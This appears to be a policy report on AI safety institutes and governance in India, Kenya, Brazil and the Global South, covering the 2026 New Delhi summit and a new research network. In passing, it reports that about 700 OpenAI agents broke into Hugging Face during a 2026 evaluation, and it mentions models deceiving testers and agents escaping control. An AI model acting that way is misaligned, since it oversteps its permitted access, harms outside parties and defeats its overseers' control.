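*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article published in the Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. The government had already announced an institute in January 2025, and the article's title leaves it unclear what had happened to it.

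Official descriptions of the institute have been inconsistent about whether it has been set up. In its call for partners in May 2025, IndiaAI wrote that the institute "has been established". In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau counted it among the new institutions under India's AI governance guidelines, and in March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working. In July, the news agency ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported that it was "being established", based on a written reply by Prasada to the lower house. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the mission intended to add to its 13 projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

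The two latest accounts deserve the most weight because they come from the people responsible for the institute, who had good reason to present it as finished if they could. "Established" in 2025 most likely meant that the government had decided to have an institute and had assigned projects to it. The institute had still not been formally constituted by October 2026. The opinion article and the announcement can therefore both be correct.

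The Press Information Bureau (2025) named Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI school at IIT Madras, as chair of the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group before the summit that India hosted in February 2026. In September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) praised the country's guidelines in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. But they wrote that India still needed "an operational layer of experts" whose daily work is to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently, which is roughly what a safety institute's staff would do.

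### Rules and benchmarks

On 7 October, Shrivastava argued mainly that AI safety regulations should come from a consultation that includes India and other countries, and should not be left to the two leading powers, the United States and China. Chinese President Xi Jinping had visited Washington in late September, and the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks.

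In the same report, Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, used to compare models. Taken literally, this is open to dispute, because tests for Indian languages, such as IndicSafe, exist. Vatsa's narrower point, that none of the models in use are tested against benchmarks developed independently in India, is harder to dismiss. IndiaAI listed benchmarks among the institute's first tasks in May 2025, and the mission chose the farming benchmark a year before Vatsa spoke. The complaint came from inside the programme, since IIT Jodhpur runs or shares two of the 13 projects.

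A government that brings its own test results to international talks can object to a proposed standard by showing where it fails, for instance on questions about caste. Without such results, it can only ask others to consider its concerns.

The domestic rules are also late. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days, which would focus on safety, security and skills and give industry a large role (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). A month after that deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had still not been released.

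Indian specialists disagree about how to regulate AI. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, interviewed for Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of high-risk and frontier systems. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model or a system causes widespread harm, but would impose binding rules now on companies that use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. Mangalwedhe's proposal fits India's situation better, because the government has far more influence over an Indian bank or hospital than over a developer in California. It also depends more on local testers, who would have to check thousands of different uses.

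### Kenya's seat in the network

The international network of safety institutes grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to the Kenya News Agency. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya. He had served on the UN's AI Advisory Body since October 2023.

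Kenya could join the International AI Safety Network through a mandated official, without having an institute or laboratory. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) reproduces the launch announcement, which described the members as safety institutes "and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The Kenyan reports of the launch name Thigo and the president's office but mention no institute.

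Members hold technical workshops, run joint tests and try to agree on how to evaluate AI. In December 2025 they met in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference, to work on automated evaluation. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they looked for consensus on good practice and for open questions. They met again in Seoul in mid-2026, with companies and civil society organisations.

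At the San Diego meeting, members also renamed the network, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with a longer title about measurement, evaluation and science, and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The narrower title suits the technical work the members had been doing, but it also makes it easier to leave out harms that are hard to measure, such as a woman's growing dependence on a chatbot.

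A member's influence in the network depends on what it contributes. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the efforts of its AI centre, which had drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests. It added that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Kenya has no comparable draft to offer, but it has contributed Kiswahili grading and some tasks for the joint tests, which the other members could not easily have supplied.

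Even this limited role has value, as India's absence from the network shows. India is not among the ten members, although the network planned to meet at India's summit in February 2026. When the network tested models in Telugu, a major Indian language, a Canadian team was responsible for the results.

*Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, from the Kenyan state broadcaster KBC, correctly called Kenya the network's first and only African member. Thigo has also described it as the only member from the Global South. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so his claim depends on how Singapore is classified. Singapore is among the richest countries in the world, so Kenya is the only member from the South if the measure is income. But Singapore also belongs to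 the Group of 77, the bloc through which developing countries coordinate at the UN, and by that measure the network has two members from the South.

Income is the better guide to safety capacity. Singapore has an institute that ran the joint multilingual tests for the other participants. Kenya has people who can write and grade a test, but it is unclear who employs them and whether they have time to test anything for a Kenyan ministry. The country has no national institute that the health ministry could ask for a second opinion on its maternity chatbot.

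A university might fill part of the gap. In July 2026, an AI centre at the Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT) became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI capacity. The centre trains people, which Kenya needs, but that role does not include a duty to test what the government buys.

### Brazil's bill and its missing laboratory

Brazil's institute is better treated as a plan than as a working body until there is evidence of a founding decision, a host and a budget. Researchers in Delhi included it in a comparison of "existing and upcoming" institutes. Brazil is not a member of the international network, but that proves little, since India is not a member either.

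Brazil's Senate passed AI bill number 2338 of 2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's version would sort AI systems by risk, require impact assessments for high-risk ones and set up a national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority. It would give public bodies the power to investigate and punish, which India's institute lacks. But regulators would still need someone to test AI systems. For example, an official who received a company's impact assessment for a diagnostic tool would need the tool tested in Portuguese, on Brazilian patients' records, before knowing whether to believe the assessment.

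India has paid for testing tools but has not yet decided what happens when a product fails. Brazil's legislators have concentrated on those consequences, but their bill leaves open who will determine whether a product has failed.

### Lessons from the existing institutes

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, covers 11 jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study compares the institutes' governance, objectives and functions to identify lessons for newcomers. The Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported the project.

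The researchers' main finding is that countries in the Global South can't simply copy the existing institutes, because money and technical resources are scarcer and local risks such as bias and low digital literacy need more attention. They also found that the South's weak representation in international safety work can limit how its institutes function and which partners they find. They recommend that new institutes involve several kinds of stakeholders in governance, seek more international representation and choose carefully where to spend their resources.

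They also warn that governments elsewhere are shifting from safety towards innovation, and that this could affect the South. The new names of the American institute and the international network are consistent with this shift. If a small institute adopts the agenda of a larger partner, the partner may drop subjects that matter to the smaller one.

The advice on governance is the most useful for India. IndiaAI's main job is to expand the country's AI industry, and only 0.2 per cent of the mission's money goes to the safety programme. If a test showed that a model built with the mission's chips gave dangerous advice in Bengali, IndiaAI itself would have to decide whether to publish the result. A board with outside members, or a rule that all results become public after a fixed period, would make the result harder to withhold. The advice on spending is too general to settle the harder question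 of whether a country with few testers should have its own institute at all.

### National, shared or borrowed

*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* argues for national institutes. Podar, Baffour and colleagues from Encode, a youth organisation with groups in several countries, wrote it before the Paris summit of February 2025. They asked richer countries to help set up institutes through partnerships, fellowships, joint emergency procedures and plans adapted to each country. They proposed a feasibility study within six months and implementation within two years, which would have meant by early 2027.

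One of their arguments is that companies will take risky products to wherever the rules are weakest, just as rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weak environmental laws in the 1980s and 1990s. Another is that local experts notice dangers that outsiders miss. Mobile money lifted an estimated 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, but it also brought opaque pricing and new kinds of fraud. Policymakers in the region had to work out responses that others could learn from.

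Their third comparison is the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Producers had contaminated milk and infant formula with melamine, harming more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America imposed bans. Podar and colleagues use the case to show that weak oversight in one country can hurt people everywhere. It supports national institutes less well than they suggest, because a country could ban the milk without detecting the melamine itself, as long as it had reliable results from elsewhere and a domestic authority that could act on them. Countries might be able to divide the work of AI oversight in the same way.

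A regional institute is the obvious way to organise this testing, because Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could all use the results of one Kiswahili test. Writing the test's 680 prompts and having two people grade the answers takes only about 180 hours, so the countries would save more by sharing engineers, computing power and permanent staff. An institute representing several markets would also be more likely than a single health ministry to get access to a model before its release.

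However, governments sharing a regional institute would have to agree on what to test. A country holding an election next month may want to know whether a chatbot spreads rumours about ethnic groups, while a neighbouring government may not want this tested. If all 55 members of the African Union had to approve an institute's list of harms, they would probably agree on very few. A regional body could avoid some of these disagreements by testing only what a member requests and charging that member for it. Health and farming advice would be the easiest to test first, since governments have fewer reasons to hide the results.

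Universities offer a quicker route, which India has in effect chosen, because they already employ linguists, doctors and computer scientists. Professors can also criticise a ministry more freely than civil servants can. But researchers get credit for new methods and rarely for repeating a test, and their grants end. The African evaluation projects of recent years had the same problem. A government can address this by paying a few universities to repeat an agreed set of tests for several years. It would still need an office to write the contracts, keep the results and report them to hospitals. Ten people could probably do this, and such an office would be closer to an institute than a programme of unconnected projects is.

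The cheapest option for a national institute is to rely on tests by others, mainly the British and American institutes and the developers. A small institute in India or Kenya would have little alternative when assessing dangerous capabilities, because it would have no right to see an unreleased model.

Safety tests developed elsewhere reflect the concerns of the people who designed them. Padmanabhuni wants tests in India to account for regional accents, caste, religion and income, which a laboratory in London has little reason to study. Developers can also miss serious problems with their own systems. Ravindran and Joshi describe how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research, in around five days during an evaluation in 2026. They say OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to get a full picture of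 what had happened.

This episode is a good reason to want independent inspectors but a weak argument for an institute in Delhi or Nairobi, because the agents were running on an American company's systems, where neither government could have sent anyone. India and Kenya would have benefited more from a rule requiring developers to report such incidents quickly to every country that uses their models. Ravindran and Joshi also call for mandatory incident reporting. A national institute would then need at least one person who could read the report, work out which hospitals and banks use the affected model, and call them.

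India's many languages and large pool of researchers make a national institute worth the cost, provided that the hub has its own staff. Kenya could begin with a small unit alongside Thigo's office that commissions tests from universities and brings the results to the network. A country of 100,000 people would do better to buy its tests from a regional body and spend its own money on an official with the legal power to refuse a product. A regional institute cannot supply that power, and without it even excellent tests are only advisory.

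## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

Several of the existing safety institutes grew out of a series of international AI summits that began in 2023. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first of these summits held in the Global South and the first whose final declaration did not contain the word "safety".

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

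The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a closed meeting about the risks of frontier models. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) trace how the agenda changed after that. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, and Britain, the United States and Singapore were among the countries that set up AI safety institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of governments called for a network of these institutes. Sixteen companies also signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models.

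France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025 with India as co-host, widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and access to infrastructure. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, complained there of "hand-wringing about safety" (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though one of Britain's objections was that the statement did too little about national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

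India continued in the direction set in Paris. Its government wanted to talk less about how companies build and govern the most capable models and more about how AI could reach farmers, patients and schoolchildren. Of the summit's seven working groups, only one, on safe and trusted AI, dealt directly with safety. The others covered skills, inclusion, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good.

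| Summit | Endorsed the main declaration | Mentions of "AI safety" | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | India, China, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Most of Africa |

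The word counts come from Singh and colleagues and are not adjusted for the length of each text, though this makes no difference to a count of zero. In New Delhi the drafters wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust" instead. The change matters because "secure" usually means protected against attackers, and a maternity chatbot that is secure in this sense may still recommend the wrong dose.

The summit was also far larger than its predecessors. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 (Brookings) to about 600,000 (Singh and colleagues). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the summit was deliberately open to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Twenty-two heads of state or government attended, but those of the United States and China did not, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

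Higher attendance does not necessarily give participants more influence. Earlier hosts always reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society, according to *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. Participants from Brookings found New Delhi more like a trade show than a policy conference. It did well as a trade show. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

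### What the governments endorsed

Reports disagree about how many countries endorsed the declaration because the list kept growing and two of the endorsers are not countries. When the Indian government announced the result on 21 February, there were 88 endorsers: 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia apparently joined last, some time before 12 March, when Brookings gave the total as 92.

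The list of endorsers is surprisingly European for a summit that promised to give the Global South a voice. It includes all 27 members of the European Union but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana are missing, as is Barbados, the host of a later summit on AI safety. The African Union Commission, which endorsed the Paris statement, is also missing. Endorsing the text would have required almost nothing of these governments, so some may simply not have got round to it.

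The declaration is not binding. The governments "take note of" or "recognize" a series of initiatives, nearly all of which they describe as voluntary, but set no deadlines and promise no money. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a $3 billion global AI fund in his opening remarks, according to The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, but the declaration does not mention a fund.

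The United States, China, Russia and Britain could all endorse the declaration partly because it contained little to object to. Singh and colleagues also credit India with balancing very different approaches to AI, which is fair. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings sees the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation.

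The most useful item for a health ministry trying to check a chatbot is the Trusted AI Commons, a planned shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Singh and colleagues describe the working group's proposal for an "AI Safety Commons", a repository for testing AI in the Global South, which appears to be the same project under an earlier name. If it works, a ministry in Malawi could start from test questions that clinicians elsewhere had already corrected. The collection will need regular updating, but the declaration names no organisation to do it. India's safety institute, an obvious candidate, did not yet formally exist.

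The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful AI projects, has made more progress. By April 2026 it had entries in a standard format that gave each project's results and the money, technology and staff it needed. One describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal systems. Singh and colleagues, whose institute helped to create the collection, want it to include projects that failed or harmed people. Those entries would be the most valuable for safety, because a ministry can learn more from a clinic that had to switch off its chatbot than from many successful launches, but companies and governments have little reason to submit them.

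### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and invited company leaders onto the stage. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced two commitments and stated the one about languages three times in slightly different words.

Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Small open models from Mistral and from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, did badly in the IndicSafe tests, but neither company is among the 11 named.

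Under the commitment on usage, companies will publish statistics drawn from anonymised data about how people use their AI. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) explains that they may do so directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so no company is late yet. Microsoft was already publishing estimates of AI use by country before the New Delhi summit, so for some signatories the promise mostly continues existing work. The stated aim is to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The statistics would help with safety only if companies also reported details such as how many people in Kenya ask a chatbot for medical advice.

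The other commitment is to test AI in more languages and cultural settings. Companies and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, while keeping "flexibility" in their tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. That flexibility will make it hard for buyers to compare the companies' results.

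A more serious weakness is that the commitment is about making AI effective, so a company could keep it without testing for safety. It could check that its model answers school questions correctly in Nigerian Pidgin without checking whether the model refuses to help with violence. Testing only for effectiveness can miss safety problems. Qwen3, for example, understood Pidgin well but often gave harmful answers in it.

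In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language commitment a "massive step forward" but worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish their results and let independent researchers test models without fear of legal action. They also want tests built around a particular use. A benchmark translated from English may barely mention tuberculosis, for example, although the disease is common in India and users there will ask about it. To build a set of tests called Samiksha, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted Indian community health workers, who could explain which words patients use and how long an answer people want.

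It is hard to establish how much more testing the companies have done since February. The Asia Group mentions no deadline for the language tests, and expects companies to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary G7 scheme in which developers describe their own practices. The OECD, which runs the scheme, was still working on a second version when the summit took place. At the summit, Anthropic announced evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations that work in India. Such partnerships are a start, but a ministry would need published results to decide whether to buy the product.

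### Acting together

The summit had a separate series of sessions on international AI safety coordination. Ministers, officials from international organisations and safety experts took part in the last one, according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post from the Indian government's e-governance division (NeGD). They discussed how developing countries could act collectively to shape the safety, standards and deployment of AI instead of remaining "rule-takers". The reasoning is that AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it and the rules are still unsettled, so countries that organise now may be able to influence them.

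Collective action is most likely to work when several countries want the same thing from a company that wants to sell in all of them. For example, even without frontier laboratories, the East African governments able to share a Kiswahili test could all refuse to buy a health chatbot until its supplier published the chatbot's results on such a test.

Countries find it much harder to make joint demands of technology companies when they are competitors. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that talk of southern solidarity hides conflicting interests. India presents itself as the world's "use case capital", Rwanda and Nigeria offer themselves as places to expand AI projects, and the United Arab Emirates attracts companies in search of capital. A government that hopes for a new data centre may not want to join its neighbours in making demands of the company that would build it.

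At the summit, on 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. In an accompanying agreement, India and the United States promised regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. India had good economic reasons to sign, but the agreement makes it less likely to lead any southern bloc that wants to impose conditions on American developers. Research institutions have fewer such conflicts of interest, and 15 of them launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit.

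### The dispute over what safety means

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, was disappointed. He told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The argument for his view is that no country can manage a dangerous model alone, because people anywhere can use it or be harmed by it. The summits were one of the few places where the American and Chinese governments met the heads of the leading companies, so leaving severe risks out of the agreements signed there means missing a chance to agree on limits.

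The texts support Brakel. In Seoul, companies promised plans for managing severe risks, whereas in New Delhi they promised statistics and language tests. Still, the New Delhi commitments left the earlier ones in place, and severe risk remained on the programme. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence that he leads. The UN scientific panel has also since taken up loss of control, but it can only advise, whereas the summits had obtained promises from companies. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, was more hopeful than Brakel and called the existence of any commitments "a good sign" that might lead to binding agreements.

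A month before the summit, Deshmukh and colleagues also observed that the original vision of safety had "diluted over time". They do not want to return to it, because they think the formal promises made at Bletchley and Seoul covered a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and dealt much less with existing harms, such as those to workers, competition and children. They add that voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

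Many of these present harms fall on poorer countries. People there label data and moderate disturbing content for AI companies, and automated welfare systems have cut some people off from their benefits. Singh and colleagues also expect India's data centre capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030, mostly in cities already very short of water, and developers do not have to do a full environmental assessment. The investments that made the summit a commercial success will add to this pressure.

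Deshmukh and colleagues were therefore not satisfied with a move from "safety" to "impact". They feared that "AI for development" would become a sales pitch to governments, and that wider access would leave control with the same few companies. The declaration largely supports their concerns. Its endorsers call for more affordable access to AI but do not address the United States and China's control of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which Nolan puts at roughly 90 per cent.

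Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and four co-authors argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) that the Global South has its own reasons to worry about the most advanced systems. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and in December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems will spread almost everywhere, as mobile phones did, and will do the most damage in societies that are already vulnerable. Many southern countries have weak state institutions, recurring wars, economies built on cheap labour, and populations with high trust in technology.

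They derive five dangers from these weaknesses: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation and the loss of local cultures. They add a sixth, that developers may fail to make such systems act on human values, which could even lead to human extinction. The sixth danger would threaten the North as much as the South, so the case for a distinctly southern interest depends on the other five.

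Their economic argument is that AI threatens the way poor countries have traditionally grown, which is by selling cheap labour to rich ones. AI first replaces work done at a computer, so companies in rich countries can bring home and automate the call-centre and IT jobs they had moved abroad. Later, robots may do the same to factory work. The poorer countries lose export income while most of the gains go to the countries that own the AI, so the poorer ones have less money to retrain people or support the unemployed.

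The argument relies on economic theory and forecasts, not on measured job losses. The effect would vary widely between countries. India, Kenya and the Philippines have many office jobs that depend on foreign clients, while a country that mainly exports copper has few. Cheap expertise could also help a small firm in Nairobi as well as a bank in London. Still, the argument shows that a serious loss is plausible for some countries, which is enough to justify planning for it.

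Their assumption that AI will become much more autonomous has held up well. Their example of an autonomous agent in 2024 was one that had ordered a pizza by telephone, and two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

These positions conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest. It is possible both that the 2023 agenda was too narrow and that the 2026 agenda left out severe risks. For example, Deshmukh and colleagues found too little about child safety in the earlier promises, and Brakel found it missing from the New Delhi outcome. India's summit gave most of its attention to spreading AI rather than to future dangers or present harms, and it set no binding rules on either.

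Abungu and colleagues also weaken the distinction between the two kinds of harm. The call-centre worker who loses a job to a highly capable system suffers a labour harm that Deshmukh and colleagues want governments to address, and the cause is the kind of system that worries Brakel. A government concerned only with today's products would miss that danger until the jobs had gone. Local testing would not reveal it either, because the AI that replaces a worker in Nairobi may run in London and may work exactly as its maker intended.

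The positions conflict over remedies. Deshmukh and colleagues want enforceable rules and a challenge to the companies' market power. They think national and local campaigns are the most effective way to achieve both, and they ask whether civil society should attend the summits at all. Russell hopes for binding international agreements, which require governments to keep meeting. Abungu and colleagues want everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over how highly capable AI develops, though a small state acting alone has little.

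These issues also require the same few people. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot send one to negotiate about loss of control, have the other check the maternity chatbot, and still study what automation will do to exports. Such a ministry could reasonably put the chatbot first, since women already rely on it, and leave most of the negotiating to a regional body. Mandatory incident reporting would be a good first demand for that body, because the same rule could cover a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and an agent that escapes its developer's control.

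## The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is a group of research and civil society organisations that plan to test AI systems in the places where people use them. They launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. By December the network had announced a large report and sent a submission to the UN, but there were no known results from its five main projects.

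### Founders and aims

The network has five founding partners: Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation; the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads; the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa; ITS Rio in Brazil; and the International Innovation Corps, which works on public projects in India. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists 15 member organisations and says they come from Africa, India and Latin America. However, some members are from elsewhere. The Khazanah Research Institute is Malaysian, the Collective Intelligence Project has its office in New York, and Cognizant is an American company that helps businesses and governments install AI.

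Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, made the case for the network at its launch. Many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have a safety or oversight institute soon, she said, so the people who write safety tests and standards may never hear their concerns. Civil society organisations can supply the missing evidence because they work close to the clinics, schools and courts that use AI and notice risks that laboratory tests miss.

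Aneja is probably right about the institutes, because the Centre for Communication Governance's comparison of existing and upcoming ones includes very few from the Global South.

The claim about evidence also has support. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), of the think tank Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do (such as deceiving its testers), from deployment risks, which come from how an institution uses it. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal. The UN scientific panel has reported translations that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". A model can make that mistake in an untested language even if it passes every test for dangerous capabilities.

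But Orembo also gives a reason to doubt that evidence will be enough. She argues that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work where courts, regulators and the press can turn a disclosure into consequences, and often fail elsewhere. A civil society report on a dangerous chatbot is a disclosure, so it may achieve least in the countries Aneja worries about most. Publishing it can also be risky. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, said at a roundtable that evening that coalitions of civil society groups can be powerful, but that governments have incentives to suppress them and young people have suffered violence (Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026)).

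The network has close ties to government and industry. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said at the launch that he had discussed the idea with Aneja some months earlier, and he promised the mission's support. Aneja said that India's safety institute would have a place on the steering committee. These ties may help the network reach officials and developers. They could also make it awkward for the network to publish test results showing that a model from India's national programme gave dangerous advice.

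### The five projects

Aneja said the network would launch five projects within a year, which gives it until February 2027.

| Project | Partners named at the launch | Planned result | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Tests of AI in more languages | An Indian benchmark that predates the network |
| Gender harms | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | A classification, to support a database of incidents | Similar work under way in another programme |
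| Public purchasing | None | Guidelines for government buyers | None known |
| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Methods suited to the South, applied to effects on jobs | None known |
| Health information systems | None | Evidence on whether AI tools help clinicians | None known |

The benchmark project has the best start, because its two partners had already built a benchmark, Samiksha, with Microsoft Research. One partner, Karya, is an Indian organisation that pays people on low incomes for digital work. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, Samiksha contains more than 20,000 real questions in 11 Indian languages and four fields. Experts advise on the subjects, ordinary users are paid to contribute, and software does much of the grading. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which dealt with health chatbots.

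Karya presented the results in December 2025, two months before the network existed, so they are not evidence of what the network can do. The network could add other countries. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes the method as "replicable", and a Kiswahili version would be a good test of that claim, since Karya already has projects in Kenya. The team would need to check the automated grading carefully. In June, a panel during gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026) again raised the limits of AI judges in multilingual work.

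The gender project aims to make incident reports comparable. If one organisation files a faked video of a woman candidate under "election interference" and another files it under "harassment", nobody can reliably count such cases. At the launch, Chair suggested a useful distinction between people who cause harm unintentionally and those who misuse a tool on purpose. She also mentioned luggage trackers that people hide in women's bags to follow them. These trackers need not contain AI, so the classification will have to specify which technologies it covers.

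Existing databases are a poor source of African cases. Okolo said that when she searches one for "Africa", it returns results about African Americans. She knew of students in Nigeria and South Africa who had trouble contesting marks given by automated systems, but had learned of such cases mainly through social media.

The Global Center on AI Governance reports that it is developing classifications and registers of gendered AI harms with community organisations. It lists this work under the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which it runs with the University of Cape Town, and the listing does not mention the network's project. The same work may serve both the hub and the network's project, which would make it hard to tell what the network added.

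GxD Hub, an Indian research group on gender and digital technology, organised the June panel. One speaker criticised evaluations that begin only after a product is in use and equate greater efficiency with better livelihoods. For example, a farming chatbot might answer twice as many questions an hour without raising any woman's income. The speaker wanted specialists from several disciplines to start evaluating the model while developers are still building it.

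ITS Rio's project on methods will study AI's effects on jobs, where much of the argument still relies on forecasts. To test these forecasts, researchers would have to follow call centres or their workers for several years and compare early adopters of AI with the rest.

The health project examines whether generative AI tools give doctors and other clinicians what they need. Evidence on this is so scarce that even a small study comparing clinics with and without a tool would be valuable.

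In May 2026 the network announced a sixth large task, a Global South AI Safety Report to appear before the Geneva summit in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report will describe how people in the South build and use AI, classify the harms and identify gaps in existing safety frameworks. At the launch, Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, had suggested a report with the same name. He had also asked for a yearly exercise in which testers try to make models misbehave, and for regional branches, which Aneja said the network was planning.

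The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed a similar review that would have covered successful uses of AI as well as harms. This design is better for a ministry deciding whether to adopt a chatbot, because the ministry also needs to know what benefits it would lose by refusing.

The report's two chairs are Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India, who helped to create Samiksha, and Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria. Both know the subject well. But in its submission to the UN, the network asks for independent evaluation instead of reliance on companies' reports about themselves, and Bali, a Microsoft employee, will help to decide what the report says about Microsoft's industry. Publishing the rules for handling such conflicts of interest would make the report more credible.

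### Procurement as a safety lever

Thigo argued at the evening roundtable that a government without an AI law can still refuse to pay for a product that fails a test, as long as the contract includes the test. He said companies dislike audits but want the government's business, so governments should demand safety tests and audits before choosing a supplier. He thought few governments were doing this.

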